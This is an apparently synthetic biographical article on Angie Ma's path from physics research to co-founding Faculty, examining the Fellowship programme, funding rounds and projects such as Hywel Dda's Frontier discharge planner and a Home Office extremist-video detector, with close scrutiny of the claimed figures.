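# Angie Ma: from physics research to co-founding Faculty

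## Physics, a failed startup, law and a PhD

Angie Ma is a physicist who co-founded Faculty, a London company that builds artificial intelligence (AI) systems for businesses and government. She started it with Marc Warner and Andrew Brookes in 2014 as a training programme for science graduates who wanted to leave academia. According to UKTN's *Faculty founder* (2024), it went on to sell software and consulting to clients such as HSBC, John Lewis and the Ministry of Defence.

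Ma changed direction repeatedly over more than a decade before co-founding Faculty. Nearly all the public information about those years comes from interviews Ma gave ten years or more after the events, and from short biographies that Ma or the company probably supplied. The fullest account is a conversation with Alejandro Cremades, who hosts a podcast for startup founders. The automatic transcript is rough and undated, but Ma mentions that the training programme had been running for ten years, which puts the interview at about 2024.

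### Physics instead of engineering

Ma first wanted to study electronic and electrical engineering. Her father is an engineer, and her family encouraged her to follow him. Then she went to a physics summer school and loved it, because physics explained natural phenomena in a way she found concrete and useful.

That alone might not have changed the plan, but Ma also missed a grade she needed for engineering. She told Alejandro Cremades that the course required three A-stars in her final school exams and that she got two A-stars and an A. (A-levels had no A-star grade until 2010, years after Ma graduated, so she was probably translating into the modern scale.) Her results were good enough for physics, and she switched. She described the change as partly a matter of chance and said she was pleased with it afterwards.

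The degree was at Imperial College London. Asians in Tech's *Angie Ma*, a short biography from her time as Faculty's chief operating officer, lists a master's degree in science from Imperial and a doctorate in physics from University College London (UCL). It gives no year for the master's and doesn't specify whether it was a four-year course or a separate degree taken after a bachelor's, since British universities teach physics both ways.

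### The database company

*Sharing the AI journey* (2024), an interview on the technology news site The Next Web (TNW), dates Ma's graduation to the dot-com boom of the early 2000s. In the podcast, Ma seems to place her first company just after the boom. Either way, she was in her early twenties and started the business with a couple of friends.

Their idea came from how slow online shops were at the time. Ma and her friends thought that badly structured databases were part of the reason, and offered to improve them. A shop's website keeps its products, prices and stock levels in a database, and looks them up whenever a customer opens a page. If the data isn't organised for that kind of search, the software may have to read every record to find the right one. An index, like the index of a book, lets it go straight to that record. TNW describes the business as one that created databases for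 online shopping, but in the podcast Ma says the founders optimised databases for a few customers. Her account is probably more accurate, since it is more detailed and in her own words.

Ma told TNW that the company "failed spectacularly", and by her account it failed quickly. The founders had no work experience, did not know how to work as a team, and fell out. Some twenty years later, Ma still thought the idea was great and could have worked. She concluded from the failure that a good idea is useless without a team able to carry it out.

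This explanation comes only from Ma, and it is hard to check because she does not name the company or her partners in these interviews, or say how much money was involved. Timing may also have mattered, since investors had turned away from online retail after the crash of 2000, but Ma does not discuss the market. The lesson stayed with her, and in the same 2024 interview she compared founding a company with someone to being in a marriage and advised founders to be very selective about their co-founders.

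### A spell in law

The failure discouraged Ma, and she told Alejandro Cremades that she was caught between her family's expectations and her own wishes. She described her family as traditionally Chinese and said they encouraged her to enter a conventional profession such as law or accounting. Law appealed to her more because she was interested in philosophy, so she decided to try it.

Ma did not stay in law. She concluded that she would make "a lousy lawyer" because her heart was not in it, although the garbled transcript suggests that she may have enjoyed the studying. Cremades spoke of her "becoming a lawyer", which goes further than the other evidence. London Tech Week's *Dr Angie Ma*, a conference biography, mentions only that she studied law, and Ma does not claim to have qualified or practised. There is no public information about where she studied law or for how long.

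Ma discussed family pressure again in Entrepreneur UK's *Tales from the Trenches* (2025), saying that her family did not see startups as a viable path and that learning to make choices by her own values was a turning point. She was talking mainly about Faculty, but the same description fits her law studies. She also recalled being unsure of her direction in her early twenties and afraid of choosing wrongly. She told the podcast that by the time she gave up law, she knew herself better and understood that she was driven by curiosity about how the world works. She went back to physics.

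### The doctorate at UCL

Faculty's leadership page, *Putting AI to work for the world*, lists Ma's doctorate as a "PhD in Physics and Applied Optics from UCL". Applied optics is the use of light to build instruments or make measurements. O'Reilly's *Angie Ma* (2019), written for a technology conference, describes her as a former nanotechnology researcher who worked on optical detection for medical diagnostics.

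Diagnosis often depends on finding a biomarker, a molecule whose presence or level is associated with a particular disease. A sample of blood or urine may contain very little of it. An optical test detects these small amounts by making the molecule alter a beam of light. The biomarker reacts with a chemical or a coated surface, and a lamp or laser shines on the sample. A detector then records some property of the light, such as how much passes through, what colour comes back or how brightly the sample glows. The instrument converts that reading into a quantity by comparing it with readings from samples of known concentration. Much of the difficulty is in distinguishing a faint signal from stray light and from the effects of everything else in the sample.

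*Cancer and Aging Biomarkers*, a 2025 review of detection technologies, classes several such techniques as optical biosensors. It also describes how nanotechnology, the engineering of structures a few millionths of a millimetre across, can help detect smaller amounts of the biomarker by using nanoparticles to amplify the signal.

One example from that review is DHOR, a portable reader for a molecule that builds up in some brain tumours and leukaemias. The device has no known connection with Ma. It uses fluorescence, in which a substance absorbs light of one colour and emits light of another. DHOR can measure the molecule in blood serum, urine or brain tissue in about five minutes. The usual laboratory methods are slower and unsuitable for bedside testing.

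Ma's contribution to this field is much harder to establish. The public record gives her field but not the title, year, supervisor or results of her thesis, and no papers can be tied to her. UCL awards a PhD only after examiners have approved a thesis, so one presumably exists, but there is no basis for saying whether anyone built on it.

The many biographies of Ma very likely go back to one text, so they do not independently confirm one another. *Inspiring women*, a profile from about 2017 on the business site Startups, describes her research in nearly the same words as the conference biography two years later, and the podcast introduction repeats them. It is also unclear whether "researcher in nanotechnology" refers to her doctorate or to a research post after it.

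### AI safety and the founders of DeepMind

About a year into her PhD in optics, Ma came to think that she was studying the wrong subject. She told Alejandro Cremades that she had joined a community interested in AI and particularly in AI safety, which is work on preventing AI systems, including ones far more capable than today's, from causing serious harm. The technology "blew me away", she said. She decided that AI was the transformative technology of the time and that she needed to move into it.

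Ma said this was sixteen or seventeen years before the interview, so in about 2007 or 2008. She did not name the community or anyone in it.

About a year later, she gave Entrepreneur UK a different account. She said the founders of DeepMind, the London AI laboratory that Google bought in 2014, had introduced her to AI during her PhD, almost two decades earlier. The magazine called it a chance encounter and described Ma as a student already interested in AI safety. In the podcast, the community came first and introduced her to AI.

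TNW's article suggests UCL as a setting for such a meeting. Ma called her time there a "great time for AI", and TNW adds in brackets, in its own words, that DeepMind's founders, Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman, attended the university at the same time. That is right about one of the three men, partly right about another and apparently wrong about the third.

Hassabis fits well. *Demis Hassabis*, a profile from the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence (an AI research centre), confirms that he took a PhD in cognitive neuroscience at UCL and that the journal *Science* listed his research on imagination and memory among the top ten breakthroughs of 2007. He finished his thesis in 2009 and stayed at UCL as a researcher for some years.

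Legg arrived later, as a researcher rather than a student. He finished his doctorate in Switzerland in 2008 with a thesis on theoretical models of superintelligent machines, then held a fellowship in finance there before joining UCL's Gatsby Computational Neuroscience Unit. He and Hassabis met at UCL in 2009.

Suleyman has no known connection with UCL. He dropped out of an undergraduate degree at Oxford at nineteen, worked on human rights policy for the Mayor of London and then helped start a consultancy that used methods from conflict resolution. He knew Hassabis through Hassabis's younger brother.

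DeepMind did not exist until late 2010. If Ma's dates are right, the people she met had not yet founded it, and Hassabis was the only one of them at UCL. Her account could still be true, because people commonly describe old acquaintances by what they later became, and a community concerned with AI safety could easily have drawn members from outside one university. Legg is a plausible member, since he was already seriously concerned about the risks of advanced AI. Ma's dates are also approximate, and if the meetings took place a year or two later, Legg would have been at UCL as well.

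The two versions are consistent if the community included at least one of the three men. That is the simplest reading, but it is an inference, as Ma has not said in either interview which of them she met or what they discussed. The 2017 profile and the 2019 conference biography mention neither AI safety nor DeepMind. Both are only a few lines long, so the omission proves little, but the story therefore depends on interviews from about 2024 onwards, when AI had become the main topic in boardrooms and an early link with DeepMind was worth mentioning.

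### Leaving research

After the discovery, Ma completed her doctorate in physics and, by her own dates, stayed in academic research for another five or six years. She does not explain why she didn't act on the discovery sooner.

Ma had chosen physics twice, but by 2013 she had concluded that academic research was not for her. She told Alejandro Cremades that she found it very stimulating intellectually but wanted to do something with more impact and quicker results.

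Ma wanted to leave academia, but she recalled that physicists had difficulty moving into other work at the time. She was in her early thirties and described herself as having no work experience and being "pretty unemployable", apparently not counting the database company. Warner, who held a research fellowship at Harvard, wanted to leave academia too. He had come across an American programme that prepared academics for jobs in industry, and as far as he and Ma could tell, Britain had nothing like it.

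## Founding ASI Data Science and the Fellowship

Data science is the use of statistics and programming to draw predictions or decisions from an organisation's data. Ma's first venture in the field was a community called Data Science Lab. *Inspiring women* reports that she founded it before ASI Data Science, and that by about 2017 it had over 2,000 active members and was one of the largest communities of data scientists in Europe.

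The profile gives no starting date for Data Science Lab, and Ma didn't mention the group when she told Alejandro Cremades how the company began. Running it would have introduced her to people who hired data scientists, which seems inconsistent with her description of herself as almost unemployable in 2013, though most of the members may have joined later. City A.M.'s *AI firm ASI Data Science raises £1.5m investment*, a news report from November 2016, mentions that the company found specialists for clients among its own fellows and "community". If "community" meant Data Science Lab, the group had become part of the business by then.

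### Who founded the company

Companies House, the official register of British companies, dates the incorporation of Advanced Skills Initiative Limited to 3 February 2014. The company traded as ASI Data Science. (Writers on AI often use ASI for artificial superintelligence, which is unrelated.)

In the podcast, Ma credits the idea to Warner, who had found the American programme. He came to her in early 2014 with a plan for the company, and she accepted without hesitation. They wanted a British version partly so that they could take the course themselves, but they ended up running it and never attended one.

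Ma told the story slightly differently in SheCanCode's *Spotlight Series*, an undated interview for a site about women in technology. She said that after Warner described the American programme to her, "I proposed we do something similar in the UK". Amazon gives her more credit in a profile that attributes the Fellowship to "Angie's vision", but the profile is promotional material about a customer of its cloud computing service. Ma herself, quoted in the profile, speaks of "my co-founders and I".

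Ma's own accounts agree that Warner found the model and that she was keen to copy it. They differ on who first suggested copying it in Britain, and none supports giving her sole credit for the idea. She has a stronger claim to having built the programme. Faculty's leadership page credits her with starting the Fellowship, and the early biography from Asians in Tech describes her as running it alongside the company's daily operations. The Fellowship was the whole business at first, so starting it was much the same as founding the company.

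Unlike the two physicists, Brookes had led an engineering team at the investment manager BlackRock. Donnelly (2017) reports in *39. ASI Data Science* that he had over ten years' experience as a computer scientist. This background probably made him the only founder with a substantial career outside universities. Ma says little in her interviews about how he joined.

Ma had real power over the company as well as the title of co-founder, which has no legal meaning in Britain. Companies House lists her as a director and, until 5 November 2019, as a person with significant control, which usually means holding more than a quarter of the shares or votes. Warner lost the same status on the same day. The company also issued new shares that day, so new investors probably diluted both founders' holdings below the threshold.

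Companies House's *Andrew BROOKES* lists one directorship, of a related nominee company, from November 2019. Ma and Warner therefore seem to have controlled ASI Data Science in its early years, while Brookes seems to have been a smaller shareholder or an employee with the title of founder. The evidence is thin, because the register sometimes splits one person's directorships across several entries.

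Daniel Hulme, who ran the AI company Satalia and taught at UCL, has also used the title of co-founder. Big Data Week's *Daniel Hulme*, a conference biography, calls him a co-founder of "the ASI that transitions scientists into industry". London Speaker Bureau's *Daniel Hulme* still described him in 2026 as a co-founder and director of Faculty. The company's own announcements name only Warner, Ma and Brookes as co-founders, and it is unclear what Hulme did for it.

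### Why Ma started it

In an interview with SheCanCode, Ma said that Faculty came out of her interest in AI safety, with a mission to help businesses use AI safely. Shortly afterwards she gave a second reason, calling the founding "more serendipity than meticulous planning" and telling the story of the American programme.

The second explanation fits the early evidence better. The original name refers to skills, and Warner's short history in Faculty's *hello world* (2019) begins with the Fellowship and mentions AI safety only as a later research programme. AI safety may still have mattered to Ma personally. She told SheCanCode that she and the founders of DeepMind had belonged to the same "humanist community" concerned with threats to humanity's existence, which supports the reading that her two stories about discovering AI describe the same group of people.

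She also said that her upbringing made starting a company less daunting. Her father started a business when she was about ten, and she watched him build it from nothing. She also had experience from Young Enterprise, a scheme in which school pupils run a small company, and from the failed database business. She did not explain how her father's example fits with her family's resistance to startups.

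### How the Fellowship worked

Physicists with doctorates could often program and handle statistics, but they had little to show employers except academic papers. Employers had trouble judging whether these physicists would be useful in a business. The Fellowship let the two sides work together for a few weeks before either had to commit.

The company described the fellowship on SwitchUp, a site that lists training courses, as a "highly selective" programme for people with doctorates from leading British, European and American universities. The company later admitted master's graduates as well. Fellows received training in technical subjects and soft skills and, according to Amazon, help with their CVs and interviews.

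The company then matched each fellow with a host company and tried another host if the match failed. Each fellow had a separate project, which took about six of the eight weeks while training continued.

A retailer might, for example, want to know which customers were about to stop buying. The fellow would collect and clean the records of past orders, fit a statistical model to some of them, and check its predictions against the rest. They would then have to explain the result to managers who might know no statistics. A doctorate prepares people well for most of this work, but seldom for explaining results to non-specialists.

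At the end, the host could offer the fellow a job. Ma told Alejandro Cremades that this was "try before you buy" for both sides. She attributed much of its success to a shortage of people with these skills over the following decade.

The host company paid a fixed fee and the fellow paid nothing. Ma explained that the programme was free so that it could recruit the best people, whether or not they could afford a course. She did not say how large the fee was or whether it depended on the host hiring anyone. She also did not say whether fellows had any income during the eight weeks, which would have mattered to someone leaving a university post.

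This arrangement also gave the company a good reason to be selective, because the Fellowship depended on employers coming back for more fellows, whereas a course that charges its students earns the same money whether or not they find work. However, the number of alumni in industry is weak evidence of how much the eight weeks helped them, since most people with doctorates from leading universities who had passed a competitive selection would have found good jobs eventually.

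All the available alumni counts come from the company or from Ma. The text on SwitchUp gives more than 120 after eight rounds, or about fifteen a round. In notes to journalists in February 2019, Faculty said it had trained over 250 PhDs and moved them into industry. The leadership page gives 425 and must date from 2024 or later, since it refers to more than a decade of work. Ma told the podcast in about 2024 that there were more than 500.

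The last two figures are hard to reconcile. The page may have been out of date, or Ma may have been rounding up or counting people the company left out. Even the lower figure implies more than forty fellows a year over ten years, which is a lot for a programme that finds a separate project for each one. The fellows' employers have included the BBC, Deliveroo and Rolls-Royce.

### From training to consulting

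The fees gave ASI income from the start. It could sell a placement as soon as it had a suitable graduate and a willing host, whereas a software company usually has to spend investors' money for a year or more before it has anything to sell. ASI's main costs were finding and teaching fellows.

The placements, which host companies paid for, also introduced those companies to ASI's consulting business. After the first few rounds, according to Amazon, they began asking for help with harder data science projects. This was probably because a six-week project could show a company that its data was useful, but a single newcomer could rarely turn a trial into a system that staff relied on every day. ASI already knew the company and its data, and it had a growing pool of people it had trained.

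According to Donnelly, by May 2017 the company had completed over 150 projects, and its clients included easyJet, the BBC, Siemens and Tesco. It is unclear whether that total includes the fellows' own projects. If it does, they could account for most of it, since well over a hundred fellows had each completed one. In February 2019, the company reported more than 300 "commercial" projects across 23 industries.

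One early customer was Vote Leave, the official campaign to take Britain out of the European Union. Dominic Cummings hired the company in 2016 to do data modelling for the campaign, according to The Week's *Vote Leave’s AI firm handed government contracts worth £3m*, which draws on Guardian reporting. UKTN calls the work controversial and reports that the company said it stopped political work in 2019. Ma does not discuss the Vote Leave work in her interviews with Alejandro Cremades, TNW, SheCanCode or Entrepreneur UK.

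### SherlockML and the investors

In 2016 the company started building its first software product, which became SherlockML. Data science teams need somewhere to store large amounts of data, enough computing power to analyse it, and a way to share code and results. An organisation new to the field would have to assemble these from separate tools before anyone could do useful work. SherlockML provided them in one ready-made platform. ASI's own data scientists built it and used it daily, so they would have found many of its faults before customers did.

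The profiles credit SherlockML to the three founders together and do not describe Ma's part in it. Her documented work in those years was on the Fellowship, operations and client projects. Brookes was in charge of technology.

Ma told the podcast that the company raised money mainly to pay for this product. City A.M. reported the first known round, of £1.5m, in November 2016. Investors included LocalGlobe, a London firm set up by Saul Klein and his father Robin to back companies at the seed stage, when they are just starting, and Jaan Tallinn, one of the engineers who built Skype and a prominent funder of work on AI safety. Ma said that having revenue let the founders choose investors they respected and whose vision matched their own. She compared raising money this way to repairing a roof while the sun is shining.

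On 24 May 2021, Faculty (2021) announced a much larger investment of £30m from the Apax Digital Fund. The company planned to use the money to expand abroad, improve its technology and create more than 400 jobs. Apax had already seen the company's work at first hand as a customer.

The 2021 round brought the total to nearly £40m, so almost £10m must have come in earlier, only £1.5m of it by May 2017. The company did not break down the rest in its announcement, but the register shows eight issues of new shares between April 2019 and December 2020. Some of those shares may have gone to staff. Ma called Apax the company's second institutional investor, after LocalGlobe, although the announcement lists GMG Ventures, the Guardian Media Group's investment fund, as an existing shareholder.

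### The new name

The company changed its legal name on 4 February 2019 and began trading as Faculty three days later. By then it was selling strategy advice, training and software, and it said it wanted to bring them all, including SherlockML, under one name (Faculty, 2019). It explained its choice of word by describing a faculty as both a community and a source of "human expertise and machine intelligence".

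The name "Advanced Skills Initiative" described a training scheme, but training was now only part of the business. The new name, Faculty, kept a link with the universities the founders and fellows had come from. Warner said it better matched the company's vision for AI and suited its next phase of growth.

### Raising money as a woman

Ma's accounts of fundraising differ in tone. She told Alejandro Cremades that it had gone quite well, because the company had revenue and could be selective. She told SheCanCode that she had struggled to interest investors in the early days. She had blamed gender bias at the time, but later decided that the problem was her inexperience in pitching and selling. The accounts could both be true if the struggle came before the 2016 round, but she gives no dates for it.

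She gave Entrepreneur UK a more qualified version in 2025, saying that the problem "wasn't about bias alone but a skills gap". This version is easier to defend. Ma had come from research and had sold little before, so her early pitches may well have been poor, but she could not know how the same investors would have treated a man who gave the same pitches. Warner had also come straight from research, so his early pitches would be a useful comparison, but Ma does not discuss them.

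Industry-wide figures do not settle it either. TNW quotes research from the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, which found that companies founded by women received 3% of the venture capital invested in British AI startups over a decade. Bias could produce a share that low, but so could a shortage of women starting AI companies. Ma's case is even harder to judge because she raised money alongside two men.

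She objected to the bias explanation partly for practical reasons. She told SheCanCode that seeing her difficulties in terms of being a woman had given her a "victim mindset", whereas pitching was a skill she could improve. That is a good reason to work on pitching, but it is not evidence that investors were fair. To communicate better, she worded emails and prepared for meetings more carefully, and looked for advice in books and videos.

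Ma also relied on a group of fellow founders that met monthly, and by March 2024 she had been a member for seven years. She told TNW that women often put other people first and neglect to build such networks for themselves.

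## What Ma says AI should do, and the evidence offered

Ma wants AI to be "human-first". She told TNW in March 2024 that this means AI "designed by humans, to augment human decision making, not to replace it". The design requirement excludes very little, since people designed practically every AI system a business could buy at the time. The requirement to augment human decision making is more restrictive, because a person still has to make the decision and needs enough time and information to notice a bad prediction and ignore it. The headline of a January 2024 UKTN interview includes both "explainable" and "human-first". Explanations would help, because it is hard to overrule a prediction without knowing the reasons for it.

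In her interviews, Ma explains the idea mostly through Faculty's projects, including a discharge planner for Welsh hospitals, a detector of terrorist videos and a warning system for the NHS during the Covid-19 pandemic.

### Hospital beds in west Wales

Patients who are well enough to leave hospital often stay because nobody has arranged the care they need outside it. Ma told Alejandro Cremades that such patients occupied about a third of hospital beds in Wales. She said Faculty had helped one group of hospitals by predicting when each patient would be able to leave, so that staff could start talking to families and social services early.

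The automatic transcript gives the client's name as "huar" and later as "wild dogs", but Ma must have meant Hywel Dda University Health Board, which covers Carmarthenshire, Ceredigion and Pembrokeshire, because Faculty supplied it with this kind of system, called Frontier. Her figure of a third looks high. Audit Wales' *Urgent and Emergency Care* (2025), a report by the public auditor, puts the share in April 2025 at 15.4% across Wales and 22% in Hywel Dda. The official count leaves out patients in their first 48 hours of delay, so the real shares were somewhat higher.

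Frontier estimates a discharge date when the patient arrives. It uses data such as age, medical conditions and previous hospital stays, according to Patient Safety Learning's *AI cure for bed blocking can predict hospital stay* (2022), which summarises an article in The Times. Staff also answer questions about the patient's needs, and the software uses the answers to sort patients. Ward staff, managers and community services can then plan around the same date.

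Faculty's *Frontier Discharge Management Hywel Dda* (2022), a presentation of the business case, gives two accuracy figures. At admission, the model correctly classified 73% of the patients who stayed for 21 days or more, and it predicted the length of stay accurately for 80% of all inpatients. Faculty did not define "accurate", and the 80% figure would mean much less if a prediction could be five days out rather than one. For long stays, the model was 10% more accurate than assuming that every patient would stay for the median time on their ward. That gain is modest, although long-stay patients' care probably takes the most arranging.

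The presentation forecast that Frontier would save 3,000 bed days a year, worth £1.4m. Ma gave Cremades far larger figures, saying the hospitals had seen a 35% reduction in beds filled by people who did not need them and had saved about £40m. A later Faculty case study, *Optimising capacity and cutting costs with our AI model*, reports a 32% reduction in avoidable delays in the year after the rollout, which Faculty equates to about 85 beds and £12.5m a year. Faculty adds that this is not a cash saving, because the hospitals kept the beds open for other patients.

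£40m is almost certainly wrong as an annual figure. Audit Wales costed all of Hywel Dda's delayed discharges in 2024–25 at £27.7m. If that was the total after a 35% cut, the cut saved about £15m. Ma may have been adding up several years, or "forty" may be a transcription error for "fourteen", which would be close to Faculty's own figure.

The 32% is also doubtful as a measure of what Frontier did. Eighty-five beds over a year come to about 31,000 bed days, ten times the forecast. Companies seldom underestimate their own products that badly in a business case, so much of the improvement probably had other causes. Faculty itself mentions one, the discovery of unsafe concrete at Withybush Hospital in August 2023. Six wards there closed for a time, and a community hospital took on extra beds. Staff therefore had an urgent reason to move patients out and somewhere to send some of them.

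Hywel Dda was also changing how its wards planned discharges, and Faculty's *Presenting the opportunities of operational AI to Life Sciences Hub Wales* describes Frontier as part of that wider programme. Hywel Dda University Health Board's *Understanding the quality and experience impact realised to date* (2024) reports good progress in reducing stays of over 50 and over 100 days, but a rise from December 2023 in stays of over 21 days.

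Nobody appears to have published an independent evaluation of Frontier, and the official figures can't replace one. The Welsh Government did not formally report delays between March 2020 and March 2023, so the current series begins after the hospitals started testing the system. From April 2023 to April 2025, an average of 221 patients a month had a delayed discharge, and the last count was 223. Hywel Dda's rate fell to the Welsh average for a few months in 2024, then rose to the second highest in Wales. If Frontier helped to cut delays by a third, the improvement either came before the series began or did not last.

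Better predictions could also reduce delays only to a limited extent. Audit Wales' *Discharge Planning Progress Update* (2025) attributes about 26% of the delays in April 2025 to planning problems within the health board. An early estimate of the discharge date should help most with these delays. The most common single cause was waiting for a new package of care in the community. An early estimate lets staff request that care sooner, but it does not increase the number of carers.

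Frontier also depends on staff keeping it up to date. Hywel Dda University Health Board's *Urgent and Emergency Care Discharge Management Update* (2025) reports the results of an internal audit from October 2024. Of 174 patients, 41 had no simple or complex discharge status within 24 hours of arrival. The auditors looked more closely at 50 patients and found 15 whose planned route out of hospital did not seem to match their condition. Four had no expected discharge date, although Frontier's main purpose is to produce one. The health board has since started monthly checks and reports that the records are improving. Some hospitals were still using whiteboards instead of Frontier.

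Frontier fits Ma's definition well. The software predicts a discharge date, and clinical staff decide whether the patient is ready to leave. A date that is too late may keep a patient in a bed that someone else needs, while one that is too early may waste social workers' time on people who are not ready. Audit Wales found that some social workers already kept separate lists of patients whom wards had referred too soon. Neither mistake sends anyone home by itself, although a ward short of beds could start to treat the predicted date as a deadline.

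### The extremist video detector

Ma described the second project to Entrepreneur UK in 2025. She said that technology giants had claimed in 2018 that the job "couldn't be done", and that Faculty proved them wrong with AI that could "detect and remove extremist content within two hours".

The company was still called ASI Data Science then, and BusinessCloud's *New tech to block Islamic State terror content* (2018) names Ma as its chief operating officer. The Home Office paid £600,000 for the work, according to Flood (2018) in *Government claims it's used AI to solve the extremist video problem*. The Home Office's announcement of 13 February 2018, *New technology revealed to help fight terrorist content online*, says the software analysed a video's pictures and sound to detect propaganda from Daesh (Islamic State). Its developers trained it on more than 1,000 Daesh videos. Any platform could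 build it into its upload process to stop such videos before the public saw them.

The announcement says that in tests the tool detected 94% of Daesh propaganda with 99.995% accuracy. Accuracy normally means the share of all videos that a system classifies correctly, but the Home Office's example uses it to describe false alarms. If the tool wrongly flags 0.005% of harmless videos, it will flag 50 in every million. The Home Office likewise says that 50 in a million randomly selected videos would need human review.

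Whether 50 is a lot depends on how rare the propaganda is. If a million uploads include 100 Daesh videos, the tool finds 94 of them and also flags 50 harmless videos, so about a third of its flags are wrong. If the million include only 10 Daesh videos, it finds nine or ten and still flags 50 harmless ones, so more than four-fifths of its flags are wrong. A small team of moderators could review the flagged videos in either case. A platform that blocked every flagged video automatically would mostly block harmless videos in the second case.

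The announcement does not give the size of the tests or identify the harmless videos used in them. The choice of harmless videos matters because news reports and documentaries often contain clips of real propaganda, which makes them much harder to tell apart from it than a random video. The 94% detection rate for Daesh videos also may not hold for another group's videos, or for new Daesh videos in a different style.

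Ma's account goes beyond the announcement. The tool could detect a video, but the platform decided whether to remove or block it. The two-hour figure seems to come from another part of the announcement, which cites earlier research showing that most links to Daesh propaganda spread within two hours of its release. A platform has to act within that time, and a check during upload would need to be much faster. The Home Office also said that many major technology companies had already built detection systems for their own sites. It presented the new tool mainly as help for smaller platforms that could not afford to do the same.

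This project is the hardest to reconcile with Ma's definition of human-first AI. Baglow's *New AI software to Block Extremist Content* describes software that blocks material automatically and flags uncertain cases, so by this account people judge only those cases. A platform could instead have a moderator review every video the software would block or flag, and the tool would then support a human decision, as Ma wants. Whether the software is human-first therefore depends on how each platform uses it.

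Mistakes also affect people differently here, because hospital staff can correct a wrong discharge date while the patient is still in their care, whereas someone whose video never appears needs a way to appeal. medConfidential's *Home Office data science ethical framework* (2018), a completed ethics questionnaire about the tool, includes a question about accuracy, human oversight and recourse. The answer gives the accuracy figures from the press release.

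### The Covid-19 early warning system

During the pandemic, Faculty built what Ma called an "early warning system" for the NHS. It predicted when the health service would run out of beds or ventilators and when staff shortages might occur, so that managers could move patients, equipment or staff before a hospital ran short. The system was human-first in Ma's sense because managers still made the decisions. But if a forecast was too low, a hospital would be unprepared, and if it was too high, ventilators might stand idle while patients elsewhere needed them.

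Ma's account appears in a profile by Amazon, whose cloud service ran the system, and includes no figures for accuracy or results. Such a system is also hard to judge afterwards, because a forecast of a shortage looks wrong when managers act on it and prevent the shortage.

### Advice to companies and hopes for Britain

Ma told Cremades that senior leaders were not sure what to do with AI. She said many got caught up in the hype, rushed to buy a lot of tools and settled for short-term gains. She would rather they made strategic investments that changed how their organisations worked. She also thought the most valuable uses of AI were often less glamorous than ChatGPT, and gave the Welsh hospitals as an example.

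This is sensible advice, and it also suits Faculty, which sells strategy and custom systems. Ma did not compare companies that followed it with companies that didn't. She does see some use for cheap tools, and told Amazon that products requiring little or no programming had made AI practical for some jobs that used to need experts.

Hywel Dda University Health Board's later experience shows how hard the advice is to follow. Its *Review of Organisational Artificial Intelligence (AI) Readiness* (2026) reports what the consultancy CGI found about three years after the board began using Frontier. Even if Frontier succeeded, it had not changed the whole organisation. Outside the data science team, AI use was still at an early stage and consisted largely of productivity tools and local experiments.

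Ma told Entrepreneur UK that people increasingly saw AI as "one of the few tools that can help the UK remain competitive". She expected it to improve public services and make workers more productive, but said it must be used only in a "safe, connected and human-first way". She did not estimate how large these gains would be or say what government should do to achieve them.

### Risk and regulation

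Ma says little about the dangers of AI in these interviews, although she traces her interest in the technology to a community worried about AI safety. She told Cremades that she wanted to help organisations benefit from AI "whilst mitigating the risks because there are risks associated with it", but did not name any. In her Entrepreneur UK interview, her only reference to the risks was the word "safe". In these two interviews and the one with TNW, she did not discuss new laws, limits on the most powerful systems or the possibility of losing control of them.

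Human-first design addresses one risk, that software will make important decisions about people with nobody responsible for those decisions. It helps less when a system gives persuasive but wrong advice, because the person in charge may accept it. Faculty has had a research programme on AI safety, but Ma did not describe it in these three interviews. Neither the programme nor Marc Warner's statements are evidence of her views on regulation.

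### Women in AI

Ma told TNW that there were very few female founders in AI. She also described a young woman from her old school who had asked her for advice on getting into the industry. Before the pandemic, the woman had attended an AI workshop that Ma ran for 15- and 16-year-olds. Ma had thought at the time that nobody was interested, but the workshop had influenced the woman's career plans.

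The meeting made Ma think about how to be more visible to young women. She wanted to tell them about her mistakes as well as her achievements, because she believed inspiring people takes "vulnerability and authenticity". One former pupil is weak evidence that role models bring women into AI, and visibility alone would not give a new founder money or customers. But a workshop costs very little to run, and Ma learned of its effect only because the woman happened to get in touch years later.

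## Roles, recognition and present position

At Faculty, Ma was first chief operating officer and then chief people officer, and she now appears only as a co-founder. The company's leadership page confirms both executive posts but gives no dates, so these have to come from biographies and news reports that mention either title.

### Chief operating officer

It is unclear when Ma became COO, the executive who usually runs a company's daily business while the chief executive sets its direction. *Inspiring women* used the title for her in about 2017 and BusinessCloud in February 2018, and O'Reilly still used it for a conference in October 2019. O'Reilly's page for a March 2018 conference also calls her COO, but it is poor evidence for that year because its biography calls the business Faculty, a name the company adopted eleven months later.

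The Asians in Tech biography gives the fullest description of the job. Besides daily operations and the Fellowship, Ma was "heavily involved" in data science projects on subjects such as customer behaviour, drones, fashion and gaming. The biography also credits her, vaguely, with "operational excellence through IT innovation".

These duties overlapped because the company staffed some client projects with its own fellows. Someone who ran both the Fellowship and daily operations would have known which fellows were strong and what clients wanted.

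Ma's part in any particular project is harder to establish. O'Reilly credits her with taking complex projects from prototype to implementation. The Org, a site that publishes company organisation charts, says she "looked after" many projects, including some on customer experience and some on the Internet of Things (machines and sensors that share data over a network). This wording suggests she supervised projects rather than building the models herself, but neither biography is specific.

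She also taught managers about AI. At the October 2019 conference, she and two colleagues, Richard Sargeant and Joshua Muncke, ran a two-day introduction to AI and machine learning that included what the technology could not do for a business. According to The Org, Ma trained executives for Faculty's clients and for organisations including Ashridge Business School. This training probably also helped Faculty's sales, since managers who understand what predictions can do are more likely to buy them.

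### Chief people officer

An undated biography on The Org lists Ma as chief people officer, the executive in charge of hiring, staff development and working culture. She was still COO in October 2019, and Faculty announced a new chief people officer, Vicki Marchington, on 30 January 2023, according to Faraday Partners' *Faculty appoints Vicki Marchington as Chief People Officer* (2023). Ma therefore probably held the post at some point between those dates.

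The same biography gives the Fellowship "over 250 alumni", the figure Faculty was using in February 2019. If the number was current, Ma changed jobs soon after October 2019, but the biography's writer may have copied an old figure. It is also unclear when she left the post, because the 2023 announcement does not mention her and someone else may have held the job before Marchington.

By January 2023 Faculty had more than 300 employees, over twice as many as two years earlier, so it must have hired at least 150 people as well as replacing those who left. If Ma was in post for much of that period, recruitment would have taken up much of her time. Marchington's task was to keep the company growing without losing its collaborative culture or high standards. Ma's was probably similar, though the company was smaller then.

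In 2025, at least two years after leaving the post, Ma told Entrepreneur UK what she looked for in staff. She wanted people who were curious and learned fast, but called strong people skills "non-negotiable" because teams had to work well with each other and with customers to build systems that people would trust. The magazine credits her with building these values into Faculty's hiring and daily work. It does not explain how the company tested candidates for qualities such as empathy, and Faculty has not published staff turnover figures that might show whether the approach worked.

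### Co-founder and director

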